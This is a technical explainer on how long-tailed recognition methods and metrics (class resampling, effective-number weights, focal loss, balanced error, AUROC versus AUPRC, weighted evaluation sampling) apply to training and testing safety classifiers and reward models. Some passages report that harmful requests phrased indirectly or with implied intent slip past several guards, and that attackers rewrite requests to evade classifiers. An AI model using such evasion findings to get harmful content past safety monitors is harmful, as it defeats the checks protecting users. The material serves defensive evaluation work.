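# What long-tailed recognition research teaches about training reward models and safety classifiers

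## Long-tailed data, safety classifiers and reward models

Long-tailed recognition is the study of training classifiers on data where a few classes supply most of the examples and many classes have only a handful each. Most of the work concerns images. Photographs of dogs are much easier to collect than photographs of a rare sea duck, so a classifier trained on the available photographs will usually recognise dogs well and the duck badly. Researchers narrow that gap by changing how often they sample each class during training, how heavily they weight each mistake, or how they convert the trained model's scores into decisions.

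Developers use safety classifiers and reward models to make AI systems safer, but the examples that matter most for both tend to be scarce in the data. A safety classifier labels prompts, responses or whole conversations as harmful or harmless. A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs. For example, few people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, and most chatbots refuse those who do.

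### Head, tail and the standard benchmarks

The classes with many training examples form the head of a dataset, and the classes with few form its tail. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) describes long-tailed data as a special case of imbalanced data, with a very large number of small classes that together matter a great deal. It adds that people now often use the two terms interchangeably. That looser usage suits safety work, where a classifier may have only two classes.

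A class prior is the share of examples that belong to a class, either in the training data or in deployment. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

Much of the evidence in the field comes from two image collections. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-LT, which was made by removing images from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, until the class sizes followed a steep power law. ImageNet-LT has about 115,800 training images in 1,000 classes. The largest class has 1,280 images and the smallest has 5, an imbalance ratio of 256. With so many classes, even the largest has a prior of only about 1.1%.

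iNaturalist 2018 is naturally long-tailed, so nobody had to remove images to create the imbalance. Its 437,513 training photographs show 8,142 species and come from a website where volunteers record the wildlife they see. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017), which introduced the previous year's version, attributes the imbalance to some species being much more likely to be observed than others. In the 2018 version, the largest class has 1,000 images and the smallest has 2, a ratio of 500, according to *Rebalanced Siamese Contrastive Mining for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022).

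By convention, researchers train on the skewed data and test on balanced data. ImageNet-LT has 50 test images for every class, and iNaturalist 2018 has three validation images for every species. Researchers report accuracy over all classes and separately for many-shot classes (more than 100 training images), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (fewer than 20). Papers such as *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) still follow this protocol.

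*Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2020) questions the practicality of testing on balanced data, because the data a model receives in use may be long-tailed too. Harmful requests usually stay rare after a safety classifier is released, so developers need to know more than how well it scores on a balanced test.

### Why ordinary training favours frequent classes

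It helps to think of a neural network classifier as two parts, as Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) do in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*. The deep layers turn an input $x$ into a representation $z$, a list of numbers that summarises it. A linear classifier then computes one raw score per class,

$$s = W^\top z + b,$$

where $W$ holds one column of weights for each class and $b$ one constant for each class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the true class $y$ received:

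$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_y.$$

A confident mistake raises the loss much more than a confident correct answer lowers it. Suppose two classes have logits 2 and 0, so softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The loss is about 0.13 if the first class is the true one and about 2.13 if the second is.

Ordinary training adjusts the deep layers and the linear classifier together to reduce the average loss over the training set. Every example counts equally in that average, so the largest class of ImageNet-LT has 256 times the influence of the smallest. At each training step, cross-entropy also raises the logit of the example's true class and lowers the logits of all the others. For a class with five images, only those five examples raise its logit, and the rest of ImageNet-LT lowers it.

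Some of the resulting bias is perfectly rational. The probabilities that minimise the loss are the true chances of each class given the input, and by Bayes' rule those chances are proportional to the class prior times how typical the input is of the class:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

Suppose a blurry photograph is equally typical of two classes, one with 1,280 training images and one with 5. The best estimate under the training data favours the common class by 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. This is correct if new photographs arrive in the training proportions, but badly wrong on a balanced test, where the photograph is equally likely to belong to either class.

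The rest of the bias comes from a shortage of data. Five photographs cannot show what a species looks like from every angle and in every light, so a model trained on only five will often misclassify new ones. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2021) treats this difficulty in generalising to rare labels as distinct from ordinary training's bias towards dominant ones. The distinction matters in practice because correcting for the prior adds no information about the rare class.

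Kang and colleagues measured the combined effect by training an image network, ResNeXt-50, on ImageNet-LT in the ordinary way and testing it on the balanced test set. The table lists their accuracies beside the training-set group sizes from *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020).

| Group | Images per class | Classes | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | over 100 | 391 | 89,293 | 65.9% |
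| Medium-shot | 20 to 100 | 473 | 24,910 | 37.5% |
| Few-shot | under 20 | 136 | 1,643 | 7.7% |
| All | 5 to 1,280 | 1,000 | 115,846 | 44.4% |

The few-shot classes make up 13.6% of the classes but 1.4% of the training images, and the network misclassifies more than 90% of their test images. Kang and colleagues also found the imbalance reflected in the linear classifier, where the columns of $W$ for frequent classes were longer. Longer columns tend to produce larger logits, so a frequent class covers a wider region of representation space.

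### Balanced error

A gap like this can disappear from view when the test data is as skewed as the training data, because the head then dominates the average. The usual remedy is the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes and lets each class count equally. For $L$ classes,

$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{y=1}^{L} P(\text{wrong prediction} \mid \text{true class } y).$$

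On a balanced test set, the balanced error equals the ordinary error, so the network in the table has a balanced error of 55.6%. The two measures can differ greatly on skewed data.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, for example, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) assembled a corpus of 41,944 pairs of prompts and language model responses, of which 1,535 (3.66%) are harmful. A classifier that always answers "harmless" is right on 96.3% of this corpus. Its error rate is 0% on the harmless pairs and 100% on the harmful ones, so its balanced error is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

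A classifier that catches 80% of the harmful pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would have a balanced error of 12.5%. Its accuracy would be about 94.5%, lower than that of the program that catches nothing. Anyone choosing between the two on accuracy would pick the useless one, even though this corpus has an imbalance ratio of only about 26, roughly a tenth of ImageNet-LT's.

### How a safety classifier learns

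To build a safety classifier, developers collect prompts, responses or pairs of both, and have people or a language model label each item against a written policy. They then train a model, usually one that already handles language well, to predict the labels. As Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLiGuard*, such a classifier can check the user's prompt before generation or the response afterwards. A developer can use the verdict to refuse a request, withhold an answer or cut one off midway.

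With two labels, softmax reduces to the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ of the difference between the logits, and the training loss for one labelled text is

$$\ell_{\text{safety}} = -\log p_y, \qquad p_{\text{harmful}} = \sigma(s_{\text{harmful}} - s_{\text{harmless}}), \qquad p_{\text{harmless}} = 1 - p_{\text{harmful}}.$$

This is the image classifier's loss with two classes. Some current systems also share the image classifier's layout. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that applies a linear layer with two outputs to a small language model's final hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers. The layer starts at zero, so training begins with a probability of one half for every text and a loss of exactly $\ln 2$. The guard produces a probability at every token of a response, so it can judge the response while it is still being written.

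Other guards have more outputs. Zaratiana and colleagues' GLiGuard uses softmax for the safe-or-unsafe decision and a separate yes-or-no probability for each of 14 categories of harm. The streaming model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) predicts both a risk level and a category for the response, but its training loss includes the category only when the true label is "unsafe" or "controversial". Safe responses, however numerous, therefore provide no training signal for its response category predictor.

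Some guards generate their verdict as text, as a chatbot would, but the arithmetic is much the same. When Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two guards of this type, they applied cross-entropy only to the tokens that state the decision. In each design, the model produces a probability or score for harm, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system treats a text as harmful. Mishra and colleagues chose theirs using held-out labelled data.

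### How a reward model learns

A reward model learns from preference pairs and has no list of classes. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one marked as preferred ($y^w$) and one as rejected ($y^l$). In the standard recipe described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the marks come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. The reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$.

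The Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to the preferences. It takes the chance that one response is preferred to be the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^w)}}{e^{r(x,y^w)} + e^{r(x,y^l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big).$$

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that chance:

$$\ell_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big).$$

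If the preferred response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the model assigns that preference a probability of 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. A reward of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

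*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA on training reasoning models, gives a full-scale example. Its developers took a language model with 72 billion parameters, added a linear layer with one output to the last hidden layer, and trained it on 82,000 preference pairs. They used this reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the update favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several candidate answers.

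The Bradley-Terry loss is the two-class cross-entropy with the rewards of two responses in place of the logits of two classes. This similarity can mislead people who want to borrow methods from long-tailed recognition, because every pair contains exactly one preferred and one rejected response, so neither label is ever rare. But some kinds of prompt or response can be rare. For example, ordinary requests for help may fill most of a preference dataset, while questions about self-harm or explosives make up very little of it. For a reward model, "head" and "tail" refer to these common and rare kinds of input, which are often unlabelled.

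### The label-shift assumption

When a model is trained on skewed data and tested on balanced data, the class proportions differ between training and testing. They also differ between training and deployment when harmful requests are more or less common in use than in the training set. Such a change is called label shift if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so that $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ does not.

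*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a pneumonia detector. Developers train it in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show pneumonia. In January it reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. An outbreak would explain the increase, because more patients would have pneumonia but the disease would look the same on an X-ray as it did in August. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be a week with ten times as many harmful requests, all of familiar kinds.

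Most methods for long-tailed data rest on this assumption. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2025) calls it widely adopted, and *Rethinking Class-Balanced Methods for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from a Domain Adaptation Perspective* (Jamal, Brown and colleagues, 2020) shows that methods that weight or resample whole classes implicitly depend on it. The assumption is appealing because one number per class, the ratio of its new prior to its old one, is then enough to describe everything that has changed. Those ratios are no longer enough once an attacker starts rewriting harmful requests to get them past the classifier.

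## Deciding what is rare and which errors matter

Before choosing a method for skewed data, a developer has to work out what is rare and which errors will do the most damage in use. The answers rule out some methods. They also determine how to measure success and how many labelled examples that requires, which can be more than the developer has when prevalence is low.

### Four kinds of rarity

The simplest case is a rare label. Counting the labels in the training data and in a random sample of the traffic the model will see shows whether a label is rare in either, since the two can differ a lot. Some harms are far rarer in real traffic than the 3.66% in Mishra and colleagues' corpus. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis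 or mania. Resampling, reweighting and logit adjustment all suit a rare label.

A kind of input can also be rare within a label that has plenty of examples. One can test for this by comparing error rates across topics, languages and phrasings within that label. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) compared phrasings of instructions to a kitchen robot. They attached a harmful reason to an ordinary task, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick, and varied how openly they stated the reason. Three safety classifiers flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions when the harm was explicit, but at most 6% when it was only implied. Human annotators recognised the harm in 82% of the implied cases. Karne and Balaji suspect that the classifiers fail because they were built for chat, where people who want something harmful usually state their goal.

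Rebalancing the classes does not help with this kind of rarity. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022) showed this with photographs in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*. They built a training set with 114 images per class and sorted each class's images into six clusters of similar pictures. An ordinary network was right on 57.0% of test images from the most common clusters and 28.1% from the least common ones. Six rebalancing methods left accuracy on the least common clusters between 27.3% and 28.0%, as expected when every class already has the same number of images. Random augmentation, which distorts the training images, raised accuracy on those clusters to 31.5%, and two ensembles of networks reached nearly 33%. Another augmentation method, which blends pairs of images, did not help.

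For reward models, very good responses are also in short supply. Developers can test for this shortage by sampling responses from the language model they are about to train and counting how many are as good as those the training should eventually produce. In one experiment in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the starting model won only 5.2% of comparisons with a stronger model from the same family. Stronger models can supply the missing examples, although a reward model trained naively on those examples may learn superficial features.

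Finally, some inputs are rare in the collected data but become common in use because the model gets them wrong. When a person or a training process gains from finding an error, the frequency of an input in the training data is a poor guide to its frequency in use. These inputs form the adversarially sought tail, which needs to be measured separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, reports how often its classifiers refuse ordinary production traffic, and separately how many high-risk vulnerabilities human attackers found per thousand queries.

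| What is rare | Test | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|
| A label | Count labels in the training data and in a random sample of traffic | Resampling, reweighting, deferred reweighting, logit adjustment, decoupled training |
| A kind of input within a label | Hold the label fixed and compare error rates across kinds of input | New examples of that kind, sampling or weighting by group, some augmentation methods, ensembles |
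| Very good responses | Sample from the model to be trained and count responses of the desired quality | Responses from stronger models, grading rubrics, fresh comparisons among the best responses |
| Inputs that someone or some process seeks out | Check whether anyone gains from finding an error | Deliberate attacks before release, retraining on the successful ones, limits on repeated attempts or on optimisation |

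Many datasets have more than one of these problems, so a developer should run every test rather than stop at the first positive result. CivilComments, a collection of online comments used to train toxicity classifiers, has both rare labels and rare kinds of comment. Its largest group has 31,282 training comments and its smallest has 1,003. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on CivilComments and 11 other datasets, training more than 10,000 models. They found that existing algorithms help weak subgroups under some types of imbalance but not others.

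### Letting the use set the target

The balanced error suits a classifier whose classes all matter equally, such as one that sorts harmful messages into categories for different review teams. For a decision to block or allow, it contains a judgement about costs that is easy to overlook. Let $\pi$ be the share of items that are harmful, $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of missing a harmful item and $c_{\text{false}}$ the cost of flagging a harmless one. With recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, the expected cost per item is

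$$\text{cost} = \pi\,c_{\text{miss}}(1-R) + (1-\pi)\,c_{\text{false}}\,F.$$

If the two costs are equal, this is the ordinary error rate. Minimising the balanced error is the same as minimising this cost with $c_{\text{miss}}/c_{\text{false}} = (1-\pi)/\pi$. One miss then counts as much as about 26 false alarms at a prevalence of 3.66%, and as much as 999 at 0.1%. That ratio might be reasonable for requests for a nerve agent, but it is far too high for mild insults. A developer who can estimate the two costs should use those estimates instead of the ratio implied by the balanced error.

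It is often impossible to quantify the harm of a missed detection, but the developer knows how many false alarms the product can tolerate. At a 1% false positive rate, a service that handles a million harmless messages a day will wrongly flag 10,000 of them. A sensible target is then recall at the highest false positive rate the service can tolerate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared seven monitors this way, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts.

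Karne also questions which harmful items should count towards recall, since catching a request adds no protection if the language model would refuse it anyway. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt, and sampled eight responses to each version from the language model Gemma-4-31B-IT. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight complied. The model answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. Among the indirect requests, the guard Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of those the model refused but only 4% of those it answered. For another guard, WildGuard, the figures were 63% and 47%.

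Overall recall would therefore have overstated the protection from both guards. Karne's argument is convincing for a guard used only to stop harmful answers. A team that also uses the flags to find abusive accounts would have reason to care about refused requests too.

A reward model ranks answers rather than applying a threshold, so its errors are pairs of answers that it puts in the wrong order. The nearest equivalent of the balanced error is the share of wrongly ordered pairs, computed for each kind of prompt and then averaged across the kinds. If developers use the reward model to pick the best of several answers, mistakes among the top candidates matter most, because the order of two bad answers rarely affects the choice.

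Yang and colleagues found that improving accuracy on the worst-served group can reduce worst-case precision. A developer who reports only that group's accuracy could miss a rise in false alarms.

### What the area under a curve hides

Papers on safety classifiers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, regardless of how common harmful items are. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

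WildGuard has an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests in Karne's test, but it flags only 54% of them at a 1% false positive rate. AUROC averages recall over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, so rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the total. A classifier can therefore have an AUROC close to 1 and still miss nearly half of the harmful items at the only false positive rates a developer would use.

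The precision-recall curve depends on prevalence. The area under it, AUPRC, is the average precision across all levels of recall, and random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, simulates a rare-class classifier whose AUROC is 0.95. The classifier's average precision, a standard estimate of AUPRC, is only 0.32 because many of the items it flags are false alarms.

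Examples like this have led many researchers to treat AUPRC as the better metric for imbalanced data in general. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that this is wrong. They write both areas as averages over thresholds $t$ drawn from the scores of the harmful items:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[F(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right].$$

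Here $F(t)$ is the false positive rate at threshold $t$. AUPRC divides it by the share of all items that score above the threshold. This share is small when the threshold is high, so false positives near the top of the ranking lower AUPRC more. Swapping a harmless item with the harmful item just below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top.

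AUPRC therefore suits a review team that only has time for the highest-scoring messages. It suits a developer less well if they worry mainly about dangerous requests with low scores, because moving those requests up the ranking raises AUPRC the least. Optimising for AUPRC can also favour groups in which harm is common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose whichever change most improved AUPRC. The 5% group benefited much more, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. A guard that covers many categories of harm could favour the common categories in the same way.

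The measured precision-recall curve is also an imprecise estimate of the true one when the sample is small and the imbalance is strong, according to *Resolving power* (2023). Either area is a reasonable way to compare models before anyone knows how they will be used. Once the use is known, recall at the chosen false positive rate and the precision expected in real traffic are more informative.

### Precision at real base rates

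Precision follows from recall, the false positive rate and prevalence by Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The table shows how a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would perform on a million items at four levels of prevalence: the 3.66% in Mishra and colleagues' corpus, a round 0.1%, and the two rates that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT messages.

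| Prevalence | Harmful items | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.66% | 36,600 | 32,940 | 9,634 | 77% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, while the number of harmful items falls by a factor of 366. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half of the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% at the same recall, less than a tenth of its current rate.

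Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged request. If the system refuses every flagged request, about 11 harmless users lose an answer for each harmful request it stops. If a flag only triggers a second, more expensive check, the same classifier may be very useful, since it passes on only 1.1% of the traffic and still catches 90% of the harmful requests. In the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a simple linear classifier on the model's internal activations flags requests, and a heavier ensemble then checks them.

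The table relies on the label-shift assumption, because it uses the same recall and false positive rate at every prevalence. If harmless traffic contains kinds of message that the test set lacked, the false positive rate will change. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its open guard models, found that the smaller model wrongly flagged 16.2% of safe prompts in a group of European and Semitic languages but 68.5% in Indic languages.

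### How many examples a test needs

Recall depends only on the harmful items in the test set, so a huge test set can still give a poor estimate. To estimate a recall of $R$ to within a margin $w$ with 95% confidence, the usual normal approximation requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,R(1-R)}{w^2}$$

harmful items. For a recall of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 138. If the developer labels random items until 138 harmful ones turn up, the expected total is $n/\pi$. This comes to about 3,800 items at a prevalence of 3.66% and 138,000 at 0.1%. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the same dependence on $1/\pi$ and conclude that random sampling is impractical when the positive class is rare.

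A classifier with a perfect score on a small test can still miss harmful items in use. One that misses 1% of harmful items has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a test, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Zero misses in 300 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1%. If 0.1% of items are harmful, finding 300 harmful ones by random sampling would require labelling about 300,000 items.

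The requirement applies to every group whose recall the developer wants to know, so ten categories of harm need about 1,380 harmful items in total. The false positive rate is much easier to measure because harmless items are plentiful. With 10,000 of them, a measured rate of 1% is accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

Choosing more carefully which items to label lowers the cost. Stratified sampling divides the pool into bands, usually by classifier score, and samples each band at its own rate. Importance sampling gives each item its own probability of selection. To correct for the uneven sampling, the developer weights each labelled item by $p(x)/q(x)$, its natural frequency divided by its frequency under the sampling scheme. Estimated recall is then the total weight of the items labelled harmful that the classifier caught, divided by the total weight of all items labelled harmful.

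Suppose a pool of a million messages contains 1,000 harmful ones, and 950 of these are among the 20,000 highest-scoring messages. The developer labels one in 10 of the high-scoring messages and one in 1,000 of the rest, for a total of 2,980. The developer can expect to find about 95 harmful messages this way, while a random sample of the same size would contain about three.

Most samples will include none of the 50 harmful messages with low scores, which are the ones the classifier is most likely to miss, so the estimated recall will be too high. If a sample does include one, that message counts as 1,000 and cuts the estimate roughly in half. Choosing the bands with a different classifier helps, and so does using more of the labels on low-scoring messages.

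Marchant and Rubinstein's own method updates the sampling probabilities after each batch of labels, so that it can recover from misleading scores. They tested it on seven fully labeled datasets from areas such as fraud detection and record matching. One dataset had about 1,075 non-matching pairs of records for every matching pair. On it, random sampling estimated the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) with a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that oversampled informative items. Stratified sampling did just as badly because this version took the same fraction of every band, so matching pairs were as rare in the sample as in the dataset.

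A set of hard cases can show whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, but estimating the error rate on real traffic takes a weighted sample, which requires knowing how likely each conversation was to be chosen. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

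### Auditing the tail before weighting it

Most methods for rare labels give more weight to every rare example, including the mislabelled ones. Wrong labels also accumulate in rare classes for the same reason that a classifier's false alarms outnumber its correct flags. Suppose annotators label a million random items, 0.1% of which are harmful. They recognise every harmful item but also mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. The harmful class then contains 1,000 correct labels and 9,990 wrong ones, so giving it a large weight mostly trains the model to flag harmless text.

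A high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about the class that matters most. Two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues and agreed on 92.6% of them, but one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. These numbers imply that they agreed on only 93 (54%) of the 171 pairs that at least one of them marked as harmful.

The HaloGuard paper reviews 1,420 cases in which one of its models disagreed with the label in a public English benchmark, judging each by the written policy used to generate the models' training data. The review found that the label was wrong in 731 cases, that the model was wrong in 648, and that 41 were too ambiguous to settle. It attributed 77% of the apparent misses to benchmark mislabels, such as labelling "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, but only 3% of the apparent false positives. After these corrections, the smaller model's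 miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives persuasive examples, and its review upheld 97% of the false alarms against the model, so the judges were clearly not just excusing its errors. But the design favours the developers, who have an interest in a lower miss rate. They reviewed only the failures, so a correction could remove an error but never add one. If a benchmark wrongly labelled a dangerous request as safe and the model let it through, the case still counts as a success. The judges also applied the policy that had shaped the model's training, and judges applying another company's policy might agree with the benchmark more often. The developers call the corrected figures conservative because they did not review every failure, but that does not make up for leaving out the apparent successes.

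A more reliable audit would include a random sample of the cases where model and label agree. Reviewers would judge each item by the policy of the product that will use the classifier, without seeing the model's verdict. This is feasible for the tail, since Mishra and colleagues' whole corpus has only 1,535 pairs labelled harmful. Someone has to read them because a high training loss can come from a mislabelled harmless joke, which needs a new label, or from a dangerous request in unusual wording, which may warrant the extra weight.

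## Resampling and reweighting

Resampling changes how often each class appears during training, and reweighting changes how much each class's examples count in the loss. Both take only a few lines of code and can raise accuracy on rare classes considerably. But neither adds new examples, so both rely heavily on the few that a rare class already has.

### Sampling rules

A single exponent $q$ controls how strongly sampling favours large classes. If class $j$ has $n_j$ training examples, the chance that the next example comes from it is

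$$p_j = \frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}}.$$

Setting $q = 1$ gives ordinary sampling, which draws every example equally often. Setting $q = 0$ gives class-balanced sampling, which draws every class equally often, and $q = 1/2$ gives square-root sampling. Ordinary sampling draws the largest class of ImageNet-LT 256 times as often as the smallest, square-root sampling draws it 16 times as often, and class-balanced sampling draws both equally often.

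Progressive balancing shifts from ordinary to class-balanced sampling over the course of training. In epoch $t$ of $T$, where an epoch is as many draws as the dataset has examples,

$$p_j(t) = \Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\,p_j^{\text{ordinary}} + \frac{t}{T}\,p_j^{\text{balanced}}.$$

Kang and colleagues compared the four rules by training ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet-LT for 90 epochs, with all layers learning together.

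| Sampling rule | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($q=1$) | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Square-root ($q=1/2$) | 64.3% | 41.2% | 17.0% | 46.8% |
| Class-balanced ($q=0$) | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Progressive | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 47.2% |

All three alternatives beat ordinary sampling overall, and the few-shot classes gained the most. Full class balancing was the weakest of them and did worse than square-root sampling in every group. It raised few-shot accuracy by 7.8 points but lowered many-shot accuracy by 4.1 points, and ImageNet-LT has nearly three times as many many-shot classes as few-shot ones. Progressive balancing had almost the same many-shot accuracy as full balancing and much higher accuracy in the other groups, which suggests that the timing of the correction matters (deferred reweighting builds on this idea). The network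 still misclassified about four in five few-shot test images.

Resampling also changes the class prior the model learns, so a developer who plans to add logit adjustment has to account for the new prior.

### Class weights and the effective number of examples

Reweighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies each example's loss by a weight, which usually depends on its class:

$$\ell = -w_y \log p_y.$$

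The obvious choice is to weight each example's loss by the inverse of its class size, $w_y \propto 1/n_y$. A class of 50 examples then has the same total weight as a class of 5,000, and the expected gradient points in the same direction as under class-balanced sampling.

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that inverse-frequency weights overcorrect because many examples in a large class are near-duplicates. They model a class as a space with room for $N$ distinct examples. Each new example either falls entirely inside the part that earlier examples cover or adds one full unit. If the first $n-1$ examples cover $E_{n-1}$ units on average, the next one is redundant with probability $E_{n-1}/N$, so

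$$E_n = 1 + \beta E_{n-1}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Starting from $E_1 = 1$, this gives the effective number of examples, and the weight is its inverse:

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad w_y \propto \frac{1}{E_{n_y}}.$$

Suppose two classes have 5,000 and 50 examples and $\beta = 0.999$, so $N = 1{,}000$. Their effective numbers are about 993 and 49, so each rare example gets about 20 times the weight of a common one, instead of the 100 times it would get under inverse-frequency weighting. The 50th example of a class adds 0.95 to the effective number, while the 5,000th adds less than 0.01. With $\beta = 0$ all weights are equal, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 they approach inverse-frequency weights.

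Cui and colleagues tested this on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. At an imbalance ratio of 200, $\beta = 0.9999$ gives weights close to inverse frequency. These weights lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.3% to 31.1% but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 65.2% to 74.5%. The best setting for CIFAR-100 was $\beta = 0.9$ combined with focal loss, which gave an error of 63.8%. With $\beta = 0.9$, no example can weigh more than ten times as much as another.

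Cui and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 needs a smaller $\beta$ because its classes are narrower and hold fewer distinct examples. The size of the smallest class may matter more. At an imbalance ratio of 200, the smallest class has 25 images in CIFAR-10 but only two or three in CIFAR-100. At a ratio of 10, the smallest CIFAR-100 class has 50 images, and the same near-inverse weights lowered the error from 44.3% to 42.9%, even though the classes were just as narrow as at 200.

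The gains on natural data look less impressive beside a stronger baseline. On iNaturalist 2018, effective-number weights with focal loss raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 57.1% to 61.1%. Kang and colleagues later got 61.7% from a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, and 65.8% when they trained it longer.

The formula also uses the same $N$ for every class, because no better estimate is available. This assumption suits a safety classifier poorly, since harmless text covers every subject people write about and a single category of harm covers much less. Developers who use these weights should tune $\beta$ on validation data.

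### Focal loss

A weight can also depend on the individual example, for instance on its measured usefulness in training a reward model or on how well the classifier already handles it. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, took the latter approach for systems that find objects in photographs. Such a detector may check 100,000 locations in an image, nearly all of them easy background. Focal loss shrinks the loss of examples that the model already gets right:

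$$\ell_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y.$$

Lin and colleagues found that $\gamma = 2$ worked best. With this setting, an example's loss falls to a hundredth of its ordinary value when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, but stays at a quarter or more when that probability is 0.5 or below.

For example, a safety classifier might assign a probability of 0.99 to the correct label for each of 1,000 harmless messages, but only 0.1 to the correct label for one harmful message. Under cross-entropy, the harmless messages have a total loss of about 10.1 and the harmful one has a loss of 2.3. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, these fall to about 0.001 and 1.9, so the harmful message accounts for almost all of the loss.

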